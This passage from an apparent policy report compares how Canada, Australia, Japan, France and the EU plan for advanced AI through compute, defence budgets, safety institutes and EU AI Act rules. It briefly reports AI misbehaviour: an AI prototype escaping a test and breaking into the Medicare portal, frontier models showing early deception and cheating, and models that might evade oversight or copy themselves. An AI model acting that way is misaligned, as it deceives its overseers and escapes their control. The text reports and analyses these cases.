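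The power announced for data centres can also far exceed what their planned chips need. In its strategy, the Government of Canada praises a plan by Hypertec, a Montreal company, for over 2 GW of data centres in Europe with nearly 100,000 AI chips. That would be about 20 kilowatts per chip, more than ten times what a chip needs. Presumably the company had planned only the first chips and hoped to add the rest later.

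### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop non-US nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut both down worldwide without notice, according to the G7 Research Group. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order, and that Anthropic said it was based on national security powers. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Access returned by 1 July.

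The Canadian government had described this danger eight days before the order in *AI for All*, which said the country's infrastructure must not depend on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. Carney warned that AI "could be weaponised against us" if Canada kept relying on technology it did not own, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026).

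Two days after the order, Carney cited it in arguing that Canada and others would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", though he said nobody had done anything wrong, according to Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*.

Newsday (2026) reported from the G7 summit that Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more funding for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. He also wanted to regain access to the American models, and Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks about supplying them through "trusted partners".

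Japan had more to lose immediately. Its government and some of its banks had just gained access to Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). On 16 June a reporter asked the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, about the suspension. The reporter noted her online post saying that the understanding between the Japanese and American finance ministries had not changed, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). Her post offered reassurance about relations with Washington but did little to argue for Japanese computing power.

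The order weakens the cut-off argument for sovereign compute, because the United States withdrew models, not chips or data centres. If a Canadian company had been running Mythos on Canadian machines, Anthropic would still have had to switch it off. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council likewise concluded that computing centres on French soil might help France to negotiate but would not prevent a "kill switch" on American services.

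Sovereign compute would help if a country also had a model of its own, or an open one it had already downloaded. An office that used Fable 5 to draft letters could have switched to a weaker model with little trouble. But users such as a bank that used Mythos to find security flaws would have needed a replacement close to the frontier, because attackers might otherwise have had a better model.

Domestically built computers can also be subject to some foreign control. The bidding guide for Canada's supercomputer allows foreign companies to take part, but requires bidding groups to "limit instances" in which those companies can "unilaterally restrict use or access", The Logic reports. This is weaker than a ban, but a ban might have excluded suppliers that Canada still needs.

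In its note, the French AI and Digital Council also calls for Europe to give some of its public computing power to frontier research. This is the fourth reason, but the council wanted European frontier models mainly because Europe had just lost access to American ones, not because it expected AGI. It doubted that the most advanced models had yet brought significant productivity gains, and said claims of catastrophic danger were far from scientific consensus.

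The cut-off argument would become much stronger if AI approached human level. In June 2026, the order sent users back to older models for less than three weeks. If AI did most of a country's office work, a similar order could bring much of the economy to a halt. Neither Carney nor Macron made this argument when responding to the order, although it would have been a better reason to spend billions than the June disruption.

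## What do defence papers say about more capable AI?

In 2024 Canada's defence department mentioned the possibility of human-level AI but excluded it from its plans. Defence planners in Australia, Japan, France and the EU mostly treat AI as a component of drones, intelligence analysis and command systems. They spend far more on ships and aircraft than on AI, and many of those ships and aircraft will enter service after 2030.

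### Why Canada's defence department excluded general AI

*The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), Canada's plan for its military to become "AI-enabled" by 2030, excludes general AI. The department distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from general AI, which would match or beat people at every kind of mental work. It excludes general AI because, it notes, experts disagree on when, or even if, anyone will develop it.

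This counts as a mention, with no date or measure. It is unusually candid about an assumption on which the rest of the plan depends. But the reasoning is weak. If experts disagree about whether something will happen, planners should treat it as uncertain rather than plan as if it won't happen. The department did not apply the same rule to quantum computing. In the foreword, its top general and top civil servant wrote that the convergence of quantum technology and AI was "rapidly approaching", although experts disagreed about that too.

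A better reason to exclude general AI would have been that the department was not ready for much simpler AI. It admitted that its AI projects were fragmented, that few staff understood data, and that members with AI skills found specialising bad for their careers. Its success stories included software that could predict up to a week ahead, 75% of the time, that a ship's machinery needed repairs, and a prototype chatbot that answered questions about military dress rules. An organisation at this stage might gain little from a chapter on AGI. However, this only justifies leaving general AI out of plans for the department's own systems, because an adversary could acquire much more capable AI regardless of the department's progress.

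The strategy's description of AI was also becoming outdated when it was published, and planners who underestimate current systems are likely to underestimate later ones too. The department called even the most advanced AI narrow, but also described generative models that produced text, images, audio and computer code. In a chart comparing people with machines, it listed among AI's weaknesses that it could not learn across problems or use facts from outside its training data when making decisions. By 2024, however, anyone could paste a new document into a chatbot and ask for advice based on it.

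The strategy has no budget of its own. It promises a defence AI centre to test systems and share expertise, and requires a human "in the loop" wherever AI is involved in lethal force. The department also wrote that innovation cycles had shrunk "from decades to months" and that it would have to adapt continuously. That is hard to reconcile with its decision to set general AI aside. The plan runs to 2030, which is also the median Metaculus forecast for when general AI will arrive.

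Canada's broader defence papers are less specific. The defence policy update of April 2024, *Our North, Strong and Free*, named advanced technology as one of three trends reshaping the world. In *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026), ministers call AI and quantum computing "game-changing on the battlefield". The phrase could describe a system that plans a whole campaign or a drone that recognises a tank. The ministers add that these technologies can raise growth and productivity.

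Most of the industrial strategy's targets are economic. Over ten years, ministers want to create 125,000 jobs, raise defence exports by 50% and award 70% of defence purchases to Canadian firms. The 2025 budget pledged C$81.8 billion for defence. The strategy's share is C$6.6 billion, which is for the whole industry, including shipbuilders and ammunition makers. The strategy applies the digital-economy framing to weapons and treats AI as one more product that Canada could make and sell.

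### How AI became an Australian defence priority

The Australian Department of Defence's *National Defence Strategy* (2024) does not mention AI in its section on technological disruption, which covers missiles, satellites and cyberattacks. The strategy sets out a plan to deter attackers from a distance with submarines, missiles and other long-range weapons. It followed the 2023 Defence Strategic Review, which confirmed that Australia could no longer count on ten years' warning of a war.

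However, the department did forecast in that section that the greatest gains in military effectiveness over the coming decade would come from "better integrating existing and emerging technologies". On this view, until about 2034 a military gains more by connecting its sensors, weapons and people than by waiting for a breakthrough. Few official papers state an assumption about technology this clearly and say what period it covers. Human-level AI might not prove the forecast wrong, since an AI system could do the integrating. But in the same paragraph the department advised building up industry, supply chains and readiness, which suggests that it had more ordinary progress in mind.

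AI then quickly became a higher priority for the Australian Department of Defence. Its *Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2024) listed six research priorities for the department itself, including hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and "trusted autonomy", and put AI on a separate list for AUKUS, Australia's partnership with the United States and the United Kingdom. The department's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) made AI a national priority in its own right, alongside autonomous systems, quantum technology, lasers, undersea warfare and long-range missiles.

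The new strategy describes AI mainly as a way to decide faster. According to Information Age, which quotes the strategy, the department expects AI to offer "increased operational speed and enhanced decision-making". The department wants the armed forces to be ready to use AI in command and targeting, and against cyberattacks and misinformation. The strategy also funds early-stage technologies and research that looks for new ones. That research could pick up signs of human-level AI, but it could also focus on other technologies, such as batteries.

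Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, Tanya Monro, called the strategy "an evolution, not a revolution" at a press conference on 4 August (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). She said AI was useful wherever people had to decide quickly and had too much information to process. She described it as "a tool in the hands of the expert and the war fighter", whereas Japan's cabinet had declared three weeks earlier that AI was ceasing to be just a tool.

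Monro's description fits software that sorts satellite images, but it fits less well if the AI becomes better than the officers at planning an operation. Officers would then usually be wrong to overrule it, but if they always accepted its advice, they would have formal authority without making the decisions.

A reporter asked Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of Australia's defence force, whether the country would inevitably follow if enemies took humans out of the loop to shoot faster. Hammond replied that wars are usually won by strategic thinkers who understand that war is "a marathon, not a sprint", and talked about working with allies. He had already said that a ban on fully autonomous weapons was a decision for the government. Leaving the policy to ministers was reasonable for a military officer, but a force that has a person approve each decision gives up more speed as AI gets faster.

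### AI in every existing branch

The clearest examples of military AI in Australia are in the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), the spending plan published in April with the new National Defence Strategy. The AUKUS countries already use AI to sort through the huge amount of data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines. This lets operators concentrate on likely targets. In 2025 they also put AI models into uncrewed vehicles, which carried out surveillance and simulated strikes with a human in the loop. Australia's Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine, uses AI to steer itself and, according to Hammond, to avoid endangering sailors nearby.

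Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024, with seven priority areas: finding targets, analysing intelligence, command, logistics, uncrewed equipment, cybersecurity and office work. The main reason for the policy was that Japan's shrinking population leaves the Self-Defense Forces short of recruits. The ministry insisted that AI should support human judgement. In June 2025 it added guidelines for developing weapons that use AI, with stricter checks for riskier ones.

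Japan may soon change its wider plans. Its current National Security Strategy dates from December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and was meant to guide policy for about ten years. Takaichi set a deadline of the end of 2026 for revising the strategy and its two accompanying defence plans.

A French defence ministry task force drew up a very similar list in 2019. It wanted AI for planning and decisions, intelligence, combat by connected units, robotics, cyber operations, logistics and administration. In 2024 the ministry created AMIAD, a defence AI agency with a budget of about €300 million a year. AMIAD employs its own engineers and has a classified supercomputer just outside Paris. In January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement, which AMIAD oversees, that gives the armed forces access to Mistral's models.

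France's AMIAD is probably among the best placed of the four countries' defence bodies to use much more capable AI if it arrives, because it can run a new model on secret data without asking a foreign company. But the ministry created it so that France could master military AI without depending on other powers, which would be valuable even with today's models. The stated reasons therefore don't show that AMIAD was created to prepare for much more capable AI. France's National Strategic Review of July 2025 focused mainly on the danger of a major war in Europe's neighbourhood by 2030.

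The EU's defence white paper of March 2025, subtitled *Readiness 2030*, has the same time frame. The Commission listed seven gaps in Europe's military capability, one of which covered AI, quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare. Drones had a separate entry, as did artillery and ammunition. To help pay for these, the EU set up a €150 billion loan scheme for member states, with no fixed share for AI. Most of the white paper deals with Russia, support for Ukraine and the need for European countries to buy weapons together. In May 2025, von der Leyen told the budget conference that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026.

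The lists resemble each other because planners organise them by what armed forces already do. Every force has people who find targets, analyse intelligence and move supplies, and AI can help all of them. This is a sensible way to plan for current systems, because each branch knows its own problems. But it has no obvious place for AI that could do several of these jobs at once or change which branches a country needs.

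Very capable AI has already changed military plans in one area, cyber operations. The Strategist's *NDS 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024 AI was a background element of Redspice, Australia's cyber and signals intelligence programme. By 2026 the programme relied on AI to process growing volumes of data and to support attack and defence. Between 2024 and 2026, its planned ten-year funding rose from A$6.4–8.4 billion to A$10–15 billion, while planned spending on hardening the defence department's own networks fell by half.

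That cut was badly timed, because the government published the new figures in April 2026, the same month that Australia's banking regulator warned of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The Strategist points out that AI tools can quickly map old and vulnerable software, and that Australian command and supply systems still contain a lot of it. The department has adopted a "zero-trust" design, which makes every user and device prove its identity each time they request access and should limit the damage an intruder can do. Stronger attack capabilities may also deter some governments, but they would not deter an AI prototype that had escaped from a test, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal in June.

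### How much money goes to AI

It is hard to work out how much any of these countries spends on military AI, because most of it is inside something else. Australia's 2026 program divides its spending into 14 categories, and none of them is AI. The nearest figures in three countries are:

| | Whole programme | Nearest figure for AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2026–2036 | A$425 billion | A$12–15 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems | About 3% |
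| Japan, 2023–2027 | ¥43 trillion | About ¥1 trillion for uncrewed systems | About 2% |
| France, 2024–2030 | €413 billion | About €2 billion for AI | About 0.5% |

The shares are not directly comparable because the Australian and Japanese sums cover whole drones, most of whose cost is in engines, hulls and sensors. The French figure is closer to spending on AI itself. A fact sheet from the Australian Department of Defence (2026) splits Australia's total into up to A$8.1 billion for aircraft, A$4.5 billion for vessels and A$2.4 billion for land vehicles. Australia's drone budget has grown by A$2–5 billion since 2024, according to Open Forum's *Send in the drones*.

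A small share of spending is weak evidence that a defence ministry expects little from AI, because software costs much less than a warship and private investors have already paid to train the models that a military might use. An air force could put a far better model into an existing drone for a tiny fraction of the drone's price. Spending plans are better evidence of what planners expect to keep needing. Australia, for example, intends to spend A$71–96 billion over the decade on nuclear-powered submarines and their bases, about six times as much as on all its uncrewed systems.

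### Submarines for the 2040s

Large military equipment takes so long to build that governments have to choose it well before they know what AI will be able to do. Australia expects its first nuclear-powered submarines, bought from the United States, in the early 2030s, and the first Australian-built one in the early 2040s. Japan is developing a fighter with Britain and Italy for 2035. France plans to have a new aircraft carrier in service in 2038, and Canada wants the first of its new submarines by 2035. All these dates are later than November 2030, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI.

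These schedules help to explain why defence papers treat AI as a component. Engineers have to settle a submarine's hull size and power supply many years before launch, but a navy can replace the software every few months. Planners therefore choose the vessel first and leave the AI for later. By the time better AI arrives, most of the money is committed. It is then natural to ask how AI could improve the submarine, and much more awkward to ask whether the country still needs it, especially once thousands of shipyard jobs depend on the answer.

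The Australian submarine programme depends heavily on the assumption that submarines will remain hard to find. The department's own work with sonobuoys shows how AI could weaken that assumption. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) judged in *Transparent Oceans?* that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s as sensors and data processing improved. A submarine delivered in the early 2040s should still be in service then. The danger is easy to exaggerate, because AI can only find a signal that the sensors have picked up, and the ocean absorbs and scatters sound. AI may also help submarines to hide. But a large improvement in AI would add a risk to this A$71–96 billion investment that it would not add to a stock of artillery shells.

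Australia's personnel plans also seem to assume that AI will not soon match people at desk jobs. The Department of Defence wants 69,000 permanent military staff by the early 2030s, and about 100,000 people by 2040, including civil servants. Many will do physical work such as flying, sailing, repairs or guard duty, and human-level AI would not replace them without capable robots. Others will analyse intelligence, plan supplies or write reports. If the department expected AI to do those jobs as well as people by 2030, it might still want more sailors, but it would probably not plan for the combined total to grow steadily until 2040.

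Australia's system allows for some surprises. The government revises the strategy and the spending plan every two years, so it should be able to change them twice more, in 2028 and 2030, before the median Metaculus date. The department has also set aside some money for later in the decade without assigning it to particular equipment, because "precision of investment in future capability platforms is not yet known". Its innovation accelerator, which has up to A$4.3 billion over ten years, normally limits its missions to three years. These are good ways to deal with uncertainty about AI, although the department did not introduce them for that purpose and they cover only a small part of the budget.

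Canada has the more basic problem of slow military purchasing. In the industrial strategy, the Government of Canada admits that dividing purchases among several departments delayed urgent ones, and it has created a Defence Investment Agency to speed up the process. If buying an ordinary vehicle takes years, a military will struggle to adopt AI models that become outdated within months, whatever it expects of them.

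### Are the papers out of date?

Critics of Australia's 2026 strategy argue that it mostly repeats the one from 2024. Modern Diplomacy's *Australia’s Defence Strategy Looks to the Past While Future Threats Go Unanswered* says the government recognises the importance of AI and autonomous systems but invests modestly in them compared with warships and armoured vehicles. The critics draw their evidence mainly from Ukraine and the Middle East. Hammond made a similar point, describing how Ukraine used 117 drones, worth about a thousand dollars each, to do about $7 billion of damage to Russian bombers.

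This is a good argument for buying more cheap drones, but it has little to do with human-level AI. Existing technology is easily good enough for a drone to recognise a parked bomber. Following the critics' advice would have prepared Australia better for the wars of 2022–2026, but perhaps no better for AI that could design weapons or run a cyber campaign by itself.

The Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) focuses more on timing. It supports the strategy's direction but notes that only A$14 billion of the extra A$53 billion for equipment arrives in the first four years. It also finds that the government has moved the first stage of its military build-up, originally due by 2025, to the two years from mid-2026 without explaining why.

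About three-quarters of the extra A$53 billion would be spent after the middle of 2030. That delay is a serious weakness if the main danger is a war in 2028, but planners will know much more by then about what AI can do, an advantage the critics do not discuss. The government would benefit from waiting only if it kept some of the money free, and the submarines will probably take up a lot of it.

Supporters of the strategy think that continuity is valuable in itself. Mike Hughes of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that transforming the armed forces is a long-term job that cannot be finished in a two-year cycle (Hughes and Stewart 2026, *NDS 2026*). His colleague Colin Karotam adds that reviews now take new technology into account every two years.

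There is also a strong case for buying weapons that already work. A weapon deters an enemy only if both sides believe it will work, and soldiers may die if it doesn't. The US Army learned this from Future Combat Systems, a planned network of new vehicles, drones and sensors that depended on technologies nobody had yet perfected. It cancelled most of the programme in 2009 after spending close to $20 billion. A government that had based its defence budget on the AI forecasts of 2023 could have made a similar mistake, because the forecasters have moved their dates by years in both directions.

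But planning on proven capability is mainly a rule about what to buy. It doesn't require planners to assume that an adversary's technology will stay the same, and defence departments don't normally assume this. Australia's signals intelligence agency aims to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption by 2030, according to The Strategist, although quantum computers cannot yet break today's codes. The Australian government also stopped counting on ten years' warning of war, even though it didn't know that a war would come. It could treat AI the same way, by continuing to buy proven equipment and testing its most expensive plans against an enemy with much better AI. The Canadian department could have done the same in 2024, without deciding which experts were right about general AI.

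## What do the mandates of AI safety institutes reveal?

Defence departments mostly plan around the AI they already have, and governments rely largely on AI safety institutes to find out what newer models can do. In June 2026 Canada promised its institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks and evaluate models. Australia is giving its own A$29.8 million over four years and has said the institute "will not be a regulator". Japan, France and the EU have similar bodies, but only the EU's can help punish a company for neglecting safety.

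An institute's mandate is evidence of what officials thought was worth paying people to look for. A government that expects AI to remain an office tool has good reason to publish advice for businesses on accuracy and privacy, but little reason to test whether a model would resist being switched off or help someone make a weapon. However, officials can copy an alarming phrase into a mandate without funding any work on it, so an institute's budget, staff and published work are better evidence of how seriously they meant it.

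### The wording from Bletchley and Seoul

Much of the language came from two summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, Canada, Australia, Japan, France and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They did not mention AGI or give any dates.

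In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, the same governments and several others supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes. A day later their ministers warned of models that might "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

EU lawmakers then put the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control into the preamble of the AI Act. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says its subject includes systems that may "hinder human oversight", which is close to the Seoul wording. Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, presented his country's institute as a commitment Australia had made in Seoul. The Cabinet Office of Japan traces that country's institute to the British summit, while the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) says it followed the Hiroshima AI Process.

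The five mandates are therefore not independent judgements about the future of AI. Some governments may have founded an institute mainly because their allies were doing so. Australia announced its institute a year and a half after the Seoul summit, which does not suggest much urgency.

### What the institutes in Canada, Australia and Japan do

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples of AI risks. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, applied the digital-economy framing to safety. He hoped the institute would build trust, which would encourage AI adoption and raise productivity, The Logic reported.

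The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds outside researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and directs other projects at the National Research Council. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the C$27 million CIFAR programme was to start with known and emerging risks and leave the possible threat from AI far more intelligent than people for later. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025.

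Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes the projects being funded. Two of the larger CIFAR projects deal with fake content in the courts and with AI that handles some dialects badly. The National Research Council's 13 projects include work on detecting deepfakes, making robots safer and understanding the risks of autonomous agents. The institute also put C$1 million into a British-led programme on alignment, which is the part of its work most relevant to human-level AI because a system's goals matter more as it becomes more capable.

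Australia's institute has a broad mandate for its budget. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the Australian Government's National AI Plan, gives it responsibility for both "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and training, and "downstream" harms to people affected by the model's use. For example, a model's ability to plan a cyberattack is an upstream risk, and an unfair loan decision is a downstream harm. Kate Conroy, the institute's head, intends to work on both, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group.

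The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a ministerial submission written in November 2025, planned for in-house testing of frontier AI by 30 April 2026. In July, Charlton said the institute had been testing frontier models "with technical partners" since its first month of operations. It had hired people from Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. One of its first projects, with the Gradient Institute, examines what happens when a false or malicious instruction spreads among thousands of interacting AI agents. That could cause problems even if none of the agents were especially clever, but it would matter more if they did most of a country's office work.

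Australia's AI Safety Institute also has agreements with frontier laboratories, but it can't force them to hand over a model. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) describes a regulator that Australia proposed in November 2026, but that regulator would be separate from the institute.

The Japanese institute, set up in February 2024, is closest to an adviser for businesses. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a state body, and its purpose is to advance research, standards and evaluation methods, according to the OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026). Its best-known publications are guides to evaluating AI and to "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The first evaluation guide, from September 2024, lists ten things for companies to check, including harmful output, fairness, privacy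 and security, but the list does not include loss of human control.

Much of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) likewise covers guides, international standards and conformity assessment. This work would be useful to a hospital buying a chatbot, regardless of how the most advanced AI develops.

### How much the governments pay

The French institute, INESIA, is harder to compare because the government created it in January 2025 without a separate legal identity. It coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a group of data experts who advise regulators. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's department for business steer it jointly.

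INESIA's founding tasks were to analyse systemic risks to national security, support AI regulation and evaluate how well models work. The first task and the role of the security secretariat suggest that France was thinking about more than consumer protection. But the founding announcement did not mention any particular level of AI ability, and a government concerned only with existing models could have asked the same four organisations to cooperate.

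The dollar amounts below are rough conversions at 2025 exchange rates, and the British institute is included for comparison.

| Body | Funding | About, per year | Staff | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years; C$50 million more promised in 2026 | US$7 million before the increase | Small central office, plus outside researchers | None |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | US$5 million | Still recruiting in 2026 | None |
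| Japan | ¥380 million in a 2024 supplementary budget | US$2.5 million | 31, some shared with other bodies | None |
| INESIA (France) | Through its member organisations | No separate figure | Members' staff | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | No comparable figure | More than 125, for all its tasks | Carries out the Commission's powers under the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | About A$120 million a year | US$80 million | More than 200 | None |

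The figure for the British institute's budget comes from *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report on an Australian Senate hearing. The Japanese and British staff numbers come from the Cabinet Office of Japan, which considered Japan's institute overwhelmingly smaller than its British and American counterparts. The draft of Japan's first AI plan called for "immediately" doubling the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*.

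### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU put the concerns raised at Bletchley into law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through the economy or society. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, though the developer can argue otherwise.

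Ten thousand H100 chips, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for the gigafactories, would reach that threshold in about a month. When lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023, probably only a couple of models had passed the threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025, and the largest training runs of late 2026 may use hundreds of times as much computation as the threshold. It now covers many models that are no longer near the frontier, and passing it does not indicate that AI is approaching human level. The Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate a model below it that turns out to be unusually capable.

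A company with such a model has to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the company learns that it will, which can be before training ends. The Japanese government would usually hear about a model later than that.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles enforcement day to day.

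In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 or later, but not the duties for systemic risk. It also wanted the AI Office to supervise applications that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

The Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply with the Act. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The experts defined loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and listed deception, self-improvement and power-seeking among the possible causes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI accepted only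 the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

The code also requires a company that signs its safety chapter to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The EU therefore collects dated expectations from AI companies, although its own AI Continent plan discusses AGI without giving a date.

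These rules count as a matching measure. In the preamble to the Act, lawmakers wrote that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities, and they mentioned models that copy themselves or train other models, which the models of early 2024 could barely do. In 2025 the AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with safety testing, including one for loss of control. These steps show that officials considered dangerous levels of capability likely enough to regulate in advance, but they don't show when the EU expects human-level AI.

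### What the International AI Safety Report expects

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*. The second edition, published in February 2026, gives no agreed date for human-level AI. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research.

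The experts judged that existing systems could not escape human control but were getting better at some of the skills they would need to do so. They disagreed about how likely future systems were to escape. Charlton drew attention to their finding that frontier models were showing early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation, so there was now evidence of risks once considered theoretical.

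A minister can find support for almost any policy in such a wide range of futures. But a plan that assumes steady progress leaves out acceleration, which the governments' own review treats as plausible. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes acceleration look more likely.

The institutes test models together through an international network. In December 2025, it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The official reason was that the new name describes the members' technical work more precisely, but politics probably played a part. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States had renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so removing "safety" from the network's name presumably made it easier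 for the United States to stay.

The name change seems to have had little effect on the work. According to Australia's institute, the members' joint exercises have covered general methods for testing models, performance in different languages, and agents that might leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Telugu is a weakness, and it would be more dangerous in a more capable model. But none of these exercises directly tests whether a model would resist human control.

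### Serious preparation or a cheap substitute?

Funding a small institute can make sense for a government that doesn't know whether to expect human-level AI in, say, 2028 or 2045, because a few dozen people who test each new model could help ministers tell which is more likely. Charlton said Australia was building "a national testing capability", not a think tank. In May 2026 the country signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share methods and information, which should keep it from repeating their early mistakes. The institutes' budgets are not just left over from the summits, since Canada has doubled its original commitment in under two years.

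On this view, it also makes sense for the institutes to work on deepfakes and languages first, because new teams need practice and the skills carry over. Someone who has learned to measure whether an agent leaks data will be better at measuring whether it hides its plans. Ayres made a similar case at the Senate hearing, saying Australia's capability would "evolve over time".

The budgets are the best evidence that governments instead created the institutes as an inexpensive alternative to forming a view on human-level AI. The Government of Canada promised its institute C$50 million and set aside as much in the same strategy to help artists and other creators use AI. The A$3.5 million for the Australian institute's first financial year would pay for perhaps 20 specialists and little computing. That institute, which tests AI, also replaced an advisory body that was expected to develop the mandatory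 guardrails, according to Dudley-Nicholson, and the government gave up on binding rules at the same time.

Low funding may also limit an institute's early access to models. Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) argues that the British institute gained early access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos because it receives 16 times as much money as the Australian one. Chaney, an independent MP, proposes spending up to A$100 million a year. Funding is probably not the whole explanation, since Japan's government also obtained access to Mythos even though its institute is tiny. But a laboratory has more reason to share an unreleased model with testers who can find faults its own staff missed.

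The institutes' published work supports the same conclusion, though less clearly, because they keep some results secret for good reasons. The Canadian institute published its first blog post, on what information evaluators should share, in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. The advice is useful, but the public can't learn from it how close the government thinks AI is to having any dangerous ability.

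A more basic weakness is that the institutes' mandates in Canada, Australia and Japan do not specify any test result that would oblige ministers to act. If Australian testers found that a model could reliably deceive its supervisors, they would inform ministers and regulators, who would then have to decide what the finding meant and whether they had any power over the developer. In the EU, the Commission could order the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. A government that seriously expected such a result would probably have decided beforehand how to respond.

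For these three countries, the institutes show that governments think advanced AI is worth watching, but not that they expect it soon. Australia's budget is unusually informative because it extends so far ahead. After the first year, the institute will receive an average of almost A$8.8 million a year until mid-2029, and A$7.9 million a year from then on. Ongoing amounts like this are partly placeholders, and a later government can raise them. Still, Australia plans to give its safety institute slightly less money by the 2030–31 financial year, when the median Metaculus date for general AI falls.

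## What futures have government foresight units described?

Australia has budgeted for its safety institute through 2030–31 but has not described the AI it expects to be testing by then. Government foresight units consider such questions. Canada's main unit has focused on futures in which AI is everywhere and often unreliable. But in March 2025 the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop where participants discussed superintelligence arriving by 2030. Canada's national AI strategy, published fifteen months later, did not mention superintelligence.

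### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A foresight unit collects early signs of change, works out what they could lead to and helps officials test their plans against the results. It often does this by writing scenarios, which describe possible futures in some detail and usually carry no probability. A forecast states what will probably happen, so it can be judged against what does. For instance, the Metaculus users who expected general AI around November 2030 will have forecast badly if it has not arrived by 2037. A scenario set in 2030 that never happens can still have been useful if it helped a ministry find a weakness in its plans.

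Scenarios can include dates without predicting that the events will happen then. For example, *Foresight on AI* (2026), by Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, includes an invented letter, dated 14 January 2035, in which a car insurer apologises for setting premiums with faulty AI. This report therefore counts a scenario about AGI in 2030 as a mention, and as a dated expectation only if the publication also describes that date as likely.

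### What Policy Horizons Canada expected of AI

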